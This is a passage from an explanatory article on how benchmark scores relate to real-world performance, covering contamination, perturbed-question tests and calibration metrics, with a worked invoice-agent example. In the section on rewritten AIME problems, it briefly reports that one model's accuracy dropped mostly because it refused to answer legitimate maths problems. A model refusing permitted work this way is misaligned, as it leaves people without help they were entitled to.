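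Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, studied widely used benchmarks on which models with higher accuracy on the old data also tend to have higher accuracy on the new data. They searched for groups of related new examples on which the pattern reverses, and some of the groups they found made up more than half of the new data. Overall accuracy can hide such a reversal. If the model with higher old accuracy scores 3 points lower than another model on 60% of the new examples and 10 points higher on the other 40%, its overall accuracy is still 2.2 points higher. Because the method looks for reversals, the size of the groups shows how much an average can hide, but not how often a company would encounter such a group.

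Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested whether models that answer questions about pictures rely on misleading cues. They started from mistakes that OpenAI's GPT-4o had made on existing benchmarks and kept 124 that such a cue could explain. For example, a model might see an umbrella in a sunny photograph and answer that it is raining. Fifteen models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered 64% to 85% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 15% to 38% of the 124 misleading ones, which is below the 41% expected from random guessing.

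Yang and colleagues selected pictures that GPT-4o had gotten wrong, which made low scores likely, especially for GPT-4o. They also generated 1,240 new pictures with the same misleading cues. Every model's accuracy on these was at least 30 points below its ordinary accuracy, but o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o were the top three in both cases.

Fine-tuning a smaller model on such pictures raised its accuracy on misleading photographs with cues it hadn't trained on from 35% to 78%. Its overall performance dropped by 14 points, apparently because some of its ordinary accuracy had come from the shortcuts.

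### Tests on language models

Most of this evidence comes from image models, but a similar relationship holds for language models. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) analyzed more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. It used loss instead of accuracy. Loss falls as a model gives more probability to the correct text. A model's loss on general web text predicted its loss on benchmark questions along a smooth curve, and changing the model's size or basic design barely moved the curve.

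Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the training data greatly shifted the curve relating a model's loss on one dataset to its loss on another. Two models that are trained on the same data and reach the same loss should therefore do about equally well on new tasks, but models trained on different data may not. This matters to a company choosing between a Google model and an OpenAI model, which are trained on different data. The models the researchers trained themselves were also small, at around 420 million parameters. One of them followed the curve on a set of science questions but never scored above chance, so a model with a predictable loss is not necessarily useful.

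*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats a link between language models' accuracy on old and new data as expected, and removes its effect before comparing results across new test sets. Model rankings can still fail to hold when the language changes. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared benchmark scores with people's ratings of models answering in Basque. Average scores on Basque benchmarks agreed well with the ratings, at a rank correlation above 0.80, where 1 means the same order. Scores on English benchmarks had a positive but statistically insignificant correlation with the ratings, and scores on Spanish benchmarks had no correlation on average. The best predictors included tests originally written in Basque rather than translated from English.

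*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compares newer tests, but on only five models, which make ten pairs. Its ranking, based on conversations in European languages, put eight pairs in the same order as LMArena, a public site where people vote on answers. It agreed with GPQA, the science test, on seven pairs and with BrowseComp, a test of web research, on five, which is no better than chance. With so few models, these figures are only descriptive, and the tests differ in their tasks as well as in language.

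### Readiness for the clinic

In medicine, researchers dispute whether a benchmark score can justify putting a system to use. Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that it "fundamentally" can't. They say many top-scoring models have failed at clinical tasks that seemed closely related to the benchmarks, while others with modest scores have helped patients. They would use benchmarks to pick candidates, but base deployment decisions on other evidence such as prospective studies, which follow a system's performance on new patients as they arrive.

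A widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why the timing of a test matters. CHEST Physician describes an evaluation that excluded cases doctors had already recognized. Among the rest, only 5% of the model's alerts were correct, and it missed 80% of the high-risk cases. The share of correct alerts was low partly because sepsis is rare among the remaining patients, but a warning would have been most useful in the cases the model missed. A test that includes patients already under treatment can credit a model for detecting cases doctors have already found, as in the chest tube example.

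Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, cite a gap of 61 percentage points between evaluation and deployment in one case. They attribute such gaps to the unstated assumptions about the task and the outcome behind each test, rather than to badly made benchmarks. Because these assumptions can turn out false in a hospital, they argue that evaluators should write them down and check them. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers can and should test whether medical benchmarks capture real clinical work. A review found that only 5% of studies evaluating language models in health care used real patient data, according to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*

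Zhang and colleagues are right that a benchmark score can't establish readiness by itself, since it doesn't measure what doctors and patients do with a system's answers. But their proposal to pick candidates by score makes sense only if higher scores tend to predict better systems. Even then, a hospital that shortlists the top scorers may never try a lower-scoring system that would have helped.

### Choosing between the invoice agents

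The straight line gives the company with the invoice agent a reason to prefer a version that scores 95% to one that scores 80%, unless the better-scoring version relies on a shortcut that fails on the new invoices. It doesn't help the company choose between versions A and B, because both score 95% and any line would give them the same predicted accuracy on foreign invoices.

Suppose the true figures are 90% for version A and 60% for version B. The company could ask its clerks to enter 100 foreign invoices by hand and then run both versions on them. Treating the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

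√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.057,

or 5.7 percentage points, so a difference of 30 points would be hard to miss. The same invoices would also give the level of accuracy to within about 6 points for version A and 10 for version B.

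## What counts as new input for a language model

An input can only be out-of-distribution relative to some reference set, such as a model's training data. The photographs in ImageNet are public, so anyone can compare them with the later inputs of a classifier trained on them. The language models behind today's agents have trained on much of the public web, and most developers don't disclose exactly what they used, which makes "out-of-distribution" hard to apply. A German invoice may look like nothing in the invoice company's test and still resemble thousands in the model's training data, which the company can't inspect.

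Even with access to the training data, it can be unclear whether a test question is new, because it may be a slight variation on one the model has already seen. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), an essay on whether language models have minds, argues that this might reasonably count as seeing the question in advance, and finds no obvious threshold for how different a question has to be to count as new.

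Researchers approximate new input by changing familiar questions in ways that shouldn't matter, using questions written after the model's training data ends, or choosing a language, subject or format that is probably rare on the web.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. Suppose half of the 1,000 test invoices come from a public collection that the model trained on. The agent gets 100% of those right and 90% of the others, for a score of 95%. None of the company's future invoices have been online, so the company should expect about 90% on them. Contamination can also hide distribution shift. If the company tests the agent on foreign invoices from a public collection, the agent may do well because the model trained on them, and then do badly on new ones the company receives.

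The effect depends on how many times the test appears in the model's training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) tested this by training models on data with known numbers of copies of MATH, a set of competition math problems. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more. Further training on fresh data reduced the gain.

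Developers usually look for contamination by searching for matching text, such as 13 words in a row that a test question shares with the training data. This misses semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) reports a search for them in the public training data of Olmo 3. The search found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from the website Codeforces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Some duplication is hard to avoid. For example, one MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain one. But the training data also included word-for-word copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic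 puzzles, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed.

Contamination differs from overfitting to a test format, in which a model has trained on similar questions but not on the test questions themselves. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen 3 problems in the style of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second may only need to follow a familiar pattern. New problems in the same style would expose memorized answers but not this kind of overfitting.

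Semantic duplicates make it harder to say which inputs are new to a model. Spiesberger and colleagues generated rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and trained Olmo 3 on them. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half, and by about as much on the half the model hadn't trained on. It didn't change on a related set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 scores close to chance on those, so they may be too hard to show an improvement. The gain on the untrained half was still 10 to 11 points when duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, which is the team's estimate of the natural rate.

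### Changed questions

The best-known test of this kind is now mostly of historical interest. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions. New names don't affect the answer, and new numbers change it without changing the steps that lead to it. A model that works through those steps should therefore do about equally well on the original and new questions, while one that has memorized the originals should do worse on the new ones.

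Most of the 25 models did worse. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1% and OpenAI's o1-preview from 96.0% to 92.7%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation and hypothesized that current models were not capable of "genuine logical reasoning".

A drop like this could also mean that the new questions are harder or faulty. Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed ten versions of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right. But when Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, they found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder.

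Chance also matters, since a score of 87% on only 100 original questions has a standard error of 3.4 points. Długosz and colleagues found a statistically significant change in accuracy for 8 of the 20 models, and 4 of those changes were no longer significant after the team allowed for the larger numbers. The other models may have drops too small to detect with 100 questions. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the team found no better explanation than reliance on patterns from training.

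Mirzadeh and colleagues also added an irrelevant remark to each question, which lowered accuracy far more, to 63.1% for GPT-4o and 77.4% for o1-preview. Some of these questions are arguably faulty, though. One asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". A reader could reasonably assume the donation is supposed to affect the answer.

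Researchers can check whether changed questions are harder by giving them to people. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 popular riddles. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, spends three days in town and also leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the horse. In the altered version the cowboy leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Here the right answer changes, and the test is whether the model's answer changes with it.

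Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The 100 people in the study averaged 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones, so the altered riddles were easier for people. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that remembering the originals interfered with solving the altered versions, at least for models answering without extended reasoning, as all nine did.

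Whether the drops in accuracy have shrunk depends on how the problems are changed. When the names and numbers are new, the best models lost little accuracy even in 2024, and a small, cheap model now does about as well. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems from GSM-Symbolic. Accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the changed versions. The model solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the changed version in 5. But GSM-Symbolic was public before the model's training cutoff, so the changed problems may not have been new to it.

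*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the text of problems from AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, without changing the underlying problems or their answers. It used 13 kinds of rewriting, such as reversing the order of the words, and told the models how to undo any that needed decoding. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by up to 54% for open-weight models. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because the model refused to answer.

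More ordinary errors in text can still hurt a strong model's performance. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's score in its reasoning mode by an average of 14.7 points. An invoice agent that works from scanned text will have to process many misspelled words.

### Questions written after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. A question first written after that date can't be in the data, so a lower score on newer questions may be a sign of contamination. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test built from medical cases, 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases published after their cutoff than on the full set, though the largest drop was only 3.99%. These drops could come from contamination or from outdated knowledge, since the right treatment for a condition can change.

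Several other recent tests showed little or no drop. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) divides 1,000 data science tasks at June 2024. GPT-5.4 solved 67.6% of the 904 older tasks and 60.4% of the 96 newer ones, but the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, and GPT-5.4 mini did slightly better on the newer tasks. Using one date for every model also weakens the test, because some may have trained on later material. On the programming problems in *InteractBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no sudden drop at any release year. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports no consistent decline on recent exams. On *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on the newer questions, though GPT-5.4 had only three newer questions.

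Forecasting is an exception because once an event has happened, its outcome may be in the training data. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 points more accurate on questions settled before their training cutoff. Contamination also changed which models looked best. The ranking on all 208 questions had a correlation of only 0.53 with the ranking on 94 uncontaminated ones, where 1 would mean the same order.

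Cutoff dates are an imperfect guide to what a model has seen. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a developer may have private access to material before it becomes public. Later models can also train on any test that its makers release, so the makers have to keep collecting new questions.

A bigger limitation is that a new question may be of a familiar kind, and may even have semantic duplicates that are years old. An invoice that a regular supplier sent last week can't be in the training data, but it probably has the same layout as last year's. Versions A and B of the invoice agent would both do well on it. A steady score on newer items is therefore evidence against memorization, but not evidence that the system can handle distribution shift.

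### Rare languages and formats

Choosing inputs that are probably rare in training data, such as Basque text, comes closer to testing for distribution shift. Models' scores on English benchmarks were a poor guide to how people rated their answers in Basque. Golikov and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison, using unusual text layouts instead of a rare language. They arranged the text of each problem in a grid, running either back and forth along the rows or down one column and up the next. On the 2024 AIME problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the horizontal versions and 65% of the vertical ones. Qwen3-30B, a smaller open-weight model, solved 16% and about 1%.

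The mathematics is the same in both versions, so the layout must explain the difference. Golikov and colleagues suggest that the models do worse because they were trained on text that runs from left to right. But vertical text also splits words into single letters, so the model has more decoding to do, which might lower its accuracy even if such text were common in training.

Rarity and difficulty are hard to separate even when the training data is public. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's data. If a model does badly on the problems without duplicates, the reason may be that they are unfamiliar or just that they are hard. With a closed model, an outsider can only guess what is rare. The invoice company, for example, can't count the Hungarian invoices GPT-5.4 trained on.

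### Uneven accuracy within a test

The company can at least look for weak spots in the test it has. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a score called Harmony, from 0 to 1, that measures how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's subdomains. A higher value is supposed to mean that the overall score represents the subdomains better.

Suppose a benchmark has *k* subdomains. Let *w*ᵢ be the share of items in subdomain *i*, *a*ᵢ the model's accuracy there and μ its overall accuracy. Each subdomain first gets a closeness score, which is 1 if its accuracy equals the overall figure and falls toward 0 as the two move apart:

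*K*ᵢ = exp(−((*a*ᵢ − μ) / *b*)²)

The number *b* controls how fast the score falls. It is 1.4826 times the median distance of the subdomain accuracies from their own median, or 0.02 if that is larger. Multiplying each *K*ᵢ by *w*ᵢ and dividing by the total gives shares *p*ᵢ that add up to 1. Harmony is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread, divided by its largest possible value:

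Harmony = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log *k*

In the test with 90% typed invoices and 10% scanned ones, the agent gets 98% of the typed invoices and 68% of the scanned ones right, for an overall score of 95%. Since *b* is about 0.22, the closeness scores are 0.98 for typed invoices and 0.23 for scanned ones. The shares are about 0.975 and 0.025, and Harmony is 0.17. If the agent got 95% of each type right, Harmony would rise to 0.47, still well below 1 because typed invoices dominate the test.

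The Harmony measure can't detect uneven accuracy when a test has two subdomains of equal size. Their accuracies are always equally far from the average, so Harmony is 1 even if they are 100% and 0%. With three subdomains of equal size and accuracies of 98%, 98% and 68%, Harmony drops to 0.63.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models. Most benchmarks lack suitable subdomains, so the researchers grouped questions for which a model's predicted probabilities were similar. They then removed questions that were too much alike, taking more from benchmarks with low Harmony. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. A PubMedQA score therefore depends heavily on the benchmark's mix of questions.

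Harmony is useful for comparing many benchmarks at once, though the result depends on the choice of groups. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend it as a supplement to accuracy figures for each subdomain. Those accuracy figures are more useful to the invoice company, which can see from the 98% and 68% where the agent is weak and can reweight them for a different mix of invoices.

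## Calibration, discrimination and accuracy

The company can learn from accuracy by invoice type that its agent has trouble with scans, but not which scans the agent got wrong. To find those errors, a clerk needs a signal about each invoice. The usual signal is the agent's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its entry being right.

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

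P(answer is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1.

If the agent is calibrated and gives each of 100 entries 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be right. Discrimination depends only on how consistently the agent gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, so an agent can have either one without the other.

Accuracy determines neither calibration nor discrimination, because the company could replace every probability the agent gives without changing any ledger entries. The only link is that a calibrated agent's average confidence must equal its accuracy, here 95%, and many different sets of probabilities have that average.

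### Three versions at 95%

Suppose version A of the invoice agent gives 99% confidence to 900 of its 1,000 entries and gets 891 of them right. It gives 59% to the other 100 and gets 59 right. Version B, as before, gives every entry 99%. Version C also gets 950 right and gives every entry 95%.

Versions A and C are perfectly calibrated, and version B is overconfident by 4 points. But a clerk can use only version A's confidence scores to decide which invoices to check, because the 100 entries at 59% contain 41 of the 50 mistakes. With version B or C, the clerk would find about five mistakes by checking 100 invoices at random, and would have to check about 820 to find 41. Version C's 95% is correct, but the clerk already knew that figure from the test score.

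Researchers mostly use three measures to describe these differences. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If bin *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *n* answers, with accuracy *a*ₖ and average confidence *c*ₖ, then for *m* bins

ECE = (*n*₁/*n*) × |*a*₁ − *c*₁| + … + (*n*ₘ/*n*) × |*a*ₘ − *c*ₘ|.

The ECE is 0 for versions A and C and 0.04 for version B, which seems low given that version B's confidence is useless to the clerk. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence produces a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high, as in this case.

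AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(confidence is equal).

A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and uninformative confidence gives 0.5. Every pair ties in versions B and C, so both get 0.5. Version A has 950 × 50 = 47,500 pairs of a right and a wrong entry. The right entry has higher confidence in 891 × 41 = 36,531 pairs, and the two tie in 891 × 9 + 59 × 41 = 10,438. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (36,531 + 5,219) / 47,500, or about 0.88.

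*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that AUROC stays the same under any rescaling that keeps the forecasts in the same order. If version A gave 60% and 20% instead of 99% and 59%, its AUROC would still be 0.88, but its ECE would be 0.39.

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared gap between each confidence *p*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

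Brier score = ((*p*₁ − *y*₁)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *y*ₙ)²) / *n*.

Lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a system gets its best expected score by giving the true probability. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right, the expected score for giving *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²,

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. As *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, the score also splits into terms for calibration, resolution and uncertainty. With one bin for each confidence level and *ā* for overall accuracy,

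Brier score = average of (*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ)² − average of (*a*ₖ − *ā*)² + *ā*(1 − *ā*),

where both averages weight each bin by its number of answers. The first term is calibration. The second is resolution, which grows as the bins differ more in accuracy. The third, uncertainty, depends only on accuracy.

| Version | ECE | AUROC | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
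| A: 99% or 59% | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.0144 | 0.0475 | 0.0331 |
| B: always 99% | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0491 |
| C: always 95% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

### Getting a confidence from a language model

An image classifier calculates a probability for each label as part of its normal operation. A language model that writes "Total: 1,250.00" doesn't produce one overall probability for that answer, but there are several ways to obtain one.

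The first is to use the model's token probabilities. A model writes text one token, or word fragment, at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Multiplying token probabilities gives longer answers lower scores, so researchers often take the geometric mean per token instead. If a line of an invoice takes ten tokens at 99% each, the product is about 90% and the geometric mean is 99%. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) note in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* that when models reason at length before answering, the many unimportant tokens in the reasoning can distort the average. This is a reason to count only the tokens of the final answer.

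Token probabilities also depend on wording, so they only partly reflect correctness. A model can split its probability about evenly between "1,250.00" and "1250", though both are right. Users can't see these probabilities for many commercial models.

The second way is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model and takes one response, but the numbers tend to cluster. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three small open models. The models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and their confidence clustered at high values even when they were wrong.

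They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward based on the Brier score. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC didn't improve. In terms of the invoice agent, the training moved version B toward version C. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns only from the responses it produces, so a confidence value that it rarely gives has little chance of being rewarded. After the training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Fine-tuning the model beforehand on examples with a wide spread of confidence values improved both calibration and discrimination.

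The third way is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Zollo and colleagues define agreement as the probability that another independent response gives an equivalent answer, and they stress that this isn't the probability of being right. If the agent reads a smudged zero as the letter O every time, agreement is 100% but the entry is wrong. Ten responses cost about ten times as much as one.

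Their method reduces the cost by asking each of many practice questions only twice. One pair of answers says little, but pooling the pairs shows how often answers with a given token probability recur, and in use the system then needs just one response. Zollo and colleagues also show that, at any given confidence,

gap between confidence and accuracy ≤ gap between confidence and agreement + gap between agreement and accuracy.

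More sampling can shrink the first gap on the right, but not the second. Agreement did track accuracy fairly well in the 36 combinations of models and datasets tested.

A model's measured calibration can depend on how its confidence is measured. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared methods on 23 open models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across ten responses, and then by hedges such as "probably", which the team converted to probabilities using ratings by native speakers. Stated percentages were the worst calibrated, and most were multiples of five. Some of the verbal confidences were below 25%, the expected accuracy of a random guess among four options.

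When some of the models answered without seeing the options, hedges were better calibrated than token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.490 against 0.537, though both are very poor. Asking for a hedge also raised the average ECE of the token probabilities on multiple-choice questions from 0.11 to 0.28. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes an earlier study in which models trained on human preferences could state confidences that were more reliable than their token probabilities, the opposite of the multiple-choice result. Calling a model well calibrated therefore means little without naming the method and the type of question.

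### Bins, small samples and wrong answer keys

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose an agent assigns 98% confidence to 500 invoices and gets 460 of them right, then assigns 92% to another 500 and gets 490 right. Its accuracy is again 95%, but it is more confident in the group where it makes more errors, and its AUROC is 0.34. With ten bins of equal width, all 1,000 invoices fall into the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups separate and the ECE is 0.06. Such crowding is plausible in practice, since *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that image networks put most of their predictions into one or two of the customary 15 bins.

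ECE also tends to be too high on small tests. By chance, accuracy in a bin will be a little above or below the true rate, and because ECE ignores the direction of the gap, these deviations add up instead of canceling out. Version C's true calibration error is 0, but its expected ECE is 0.036 on a test of 20 invoices and about 0.005 on a test of 1,000. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the ECE that chance alone would produce in a group of 25 items was 0.20.

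Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. It was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and smaller when bins held equal numbers of answers than when they had equal widths. The bias also affected the choice of method for correcting confidence. When the team used ECE to choose among three methods for each of ten image models, they picked the best one only three times. With a version of ECE that adds bins only as long as accuracy keeps rising with confidence, they picked the best one seven times.

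*V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a separate model to predict where confidence is too high or too low, but its estimate is only as accurate as that model. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of calibration error is guaranteed to approach the true value without some assumption about the data.

Errors in the answer key cause a different problem, because they usually make a system look overconfident. If the key is wrong for 5% of invoices at random, version C's measured accuracy falls from 95% to about 90%, and its ECE rises from 0 to nearly 0.05. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) presents a correction. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other *k* − 1 options, then

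measured accuracy = (1 − *e*) × true accuracy + *e* × (1 − true accuracy) / (*k* − 1).

The last term covers wrong answers that happen to match a wrong label. Someone who knows *e* can solve for the true accuracy in each bin. But estimating *e* requires rechecking some of the labels, and real labeling errors are seldom random.

Faulty questions and answers in a benchmark can greatly change a model's measured accuracy and calibration. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, and corrected many faulty ones. On the questions whose text or answer they changed, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 points to 28. On the full set, its calibration error fell from 45 points to 36. Models helped to flag faulty questions and suggest repairs, so the new answer key may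 lean toward answers that models give. However, experts made the final decisions, and some old answers were plainly wrong, including a negative value for an energy that has to be positive.

### How well calibrated models are

Concern about calibration in modern AI goes back largely to Guo and colleagues. They compared LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer network from the 2010s on photographs in 100 classes. The newer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet. In their explanation, a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. In one run, this phase of training lowered the error rate on test images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities worse.

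They also found a simple remedy, temperature scaling. A classifier calculates a score *z*ᵢ for each label and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number *T*:

probability of label *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / (exp(*z*₁/*T*) + … + exp(*z*ₖ/*T*)).

A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The label with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Guo and colleagues chose *T* using separate labeled images, and the ECE of the 110-layer network fell from 16.5% to 1.3%.

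The trend toward worse calibration didn't last. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that the most recent image models were among the best calibrated. Jin, Wang and colleagues write in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) that language models are often reasonably calibrated after their initial training on text and become overconfident when developers train them on human preferences. They add that a temperature chosen on one dataset often doesn't suit another.

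Like the invoice agents, language models can do well on calibration or discrimination without doing well on both. The open models in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) discriminated well but had a high ECE. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compared two ways of training a model to give its confidence. Both had similarly low ECE, but with few labeled examples one had a worse AUROC, apparently because its confidence stayed close to average accuracy.

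*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of leading commercial models. Fifteen models answered 200 private multiple-choice questions three times each and were asked for a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, specific words from famous books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One human volunteer took the test with internet access and a minute per question. The last column of the table is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the Brier score each test-taker would get by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence, as version C does.

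| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

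Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are almost equally accurate, but Gemini's ECE is twice Sonnet's. Gemini's Brier score is no better than if it had assigned the same confidence to every answer, while Sonnet's is much better. The top two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, have the same Brier score, but accuracy contributes more to Gemini's score and confidence contributes more to Opus's.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with a confidence of 25%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. That comparison is harsher than it sounds. A guesser who is right a quarter of the time has less uncertainty in its score than a model that is right two thirds of the time. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, scored 0.191, still better than the 0.220 it would have gotten from a constant confidence.

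The test is also too small to detect small differences in calibration. With 200 answers spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance, or somewhat less if the answers cluster in a few bins. Opus 4.6 has an ECE about that low, so this measure can hardly distinguish it from a perfectly calibrated model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's ECE of 0.344 is far too high to be due to chance.

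Calibration, like accuracy, depends on the distribution of inputs, so a low ECE on one test doesn't guarantee a low ECE on another. On the corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 4.6 was right 47% of the time and had a calibration error of 32 points. The exam's calibration metric squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, which gives larger figures than ECE, but much of the difference probably comes from the harder questions.

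Developers rarely publish these measures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included them. They argue that most benchmarks could add calibration immediately, since the measures require only a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer. This is harder for open-ended writing, where many answers may be acceptable. The invoice company already has the marks for its 1,000 invoices, so it only has to save the probability the agent gives with each entry.

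## How right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

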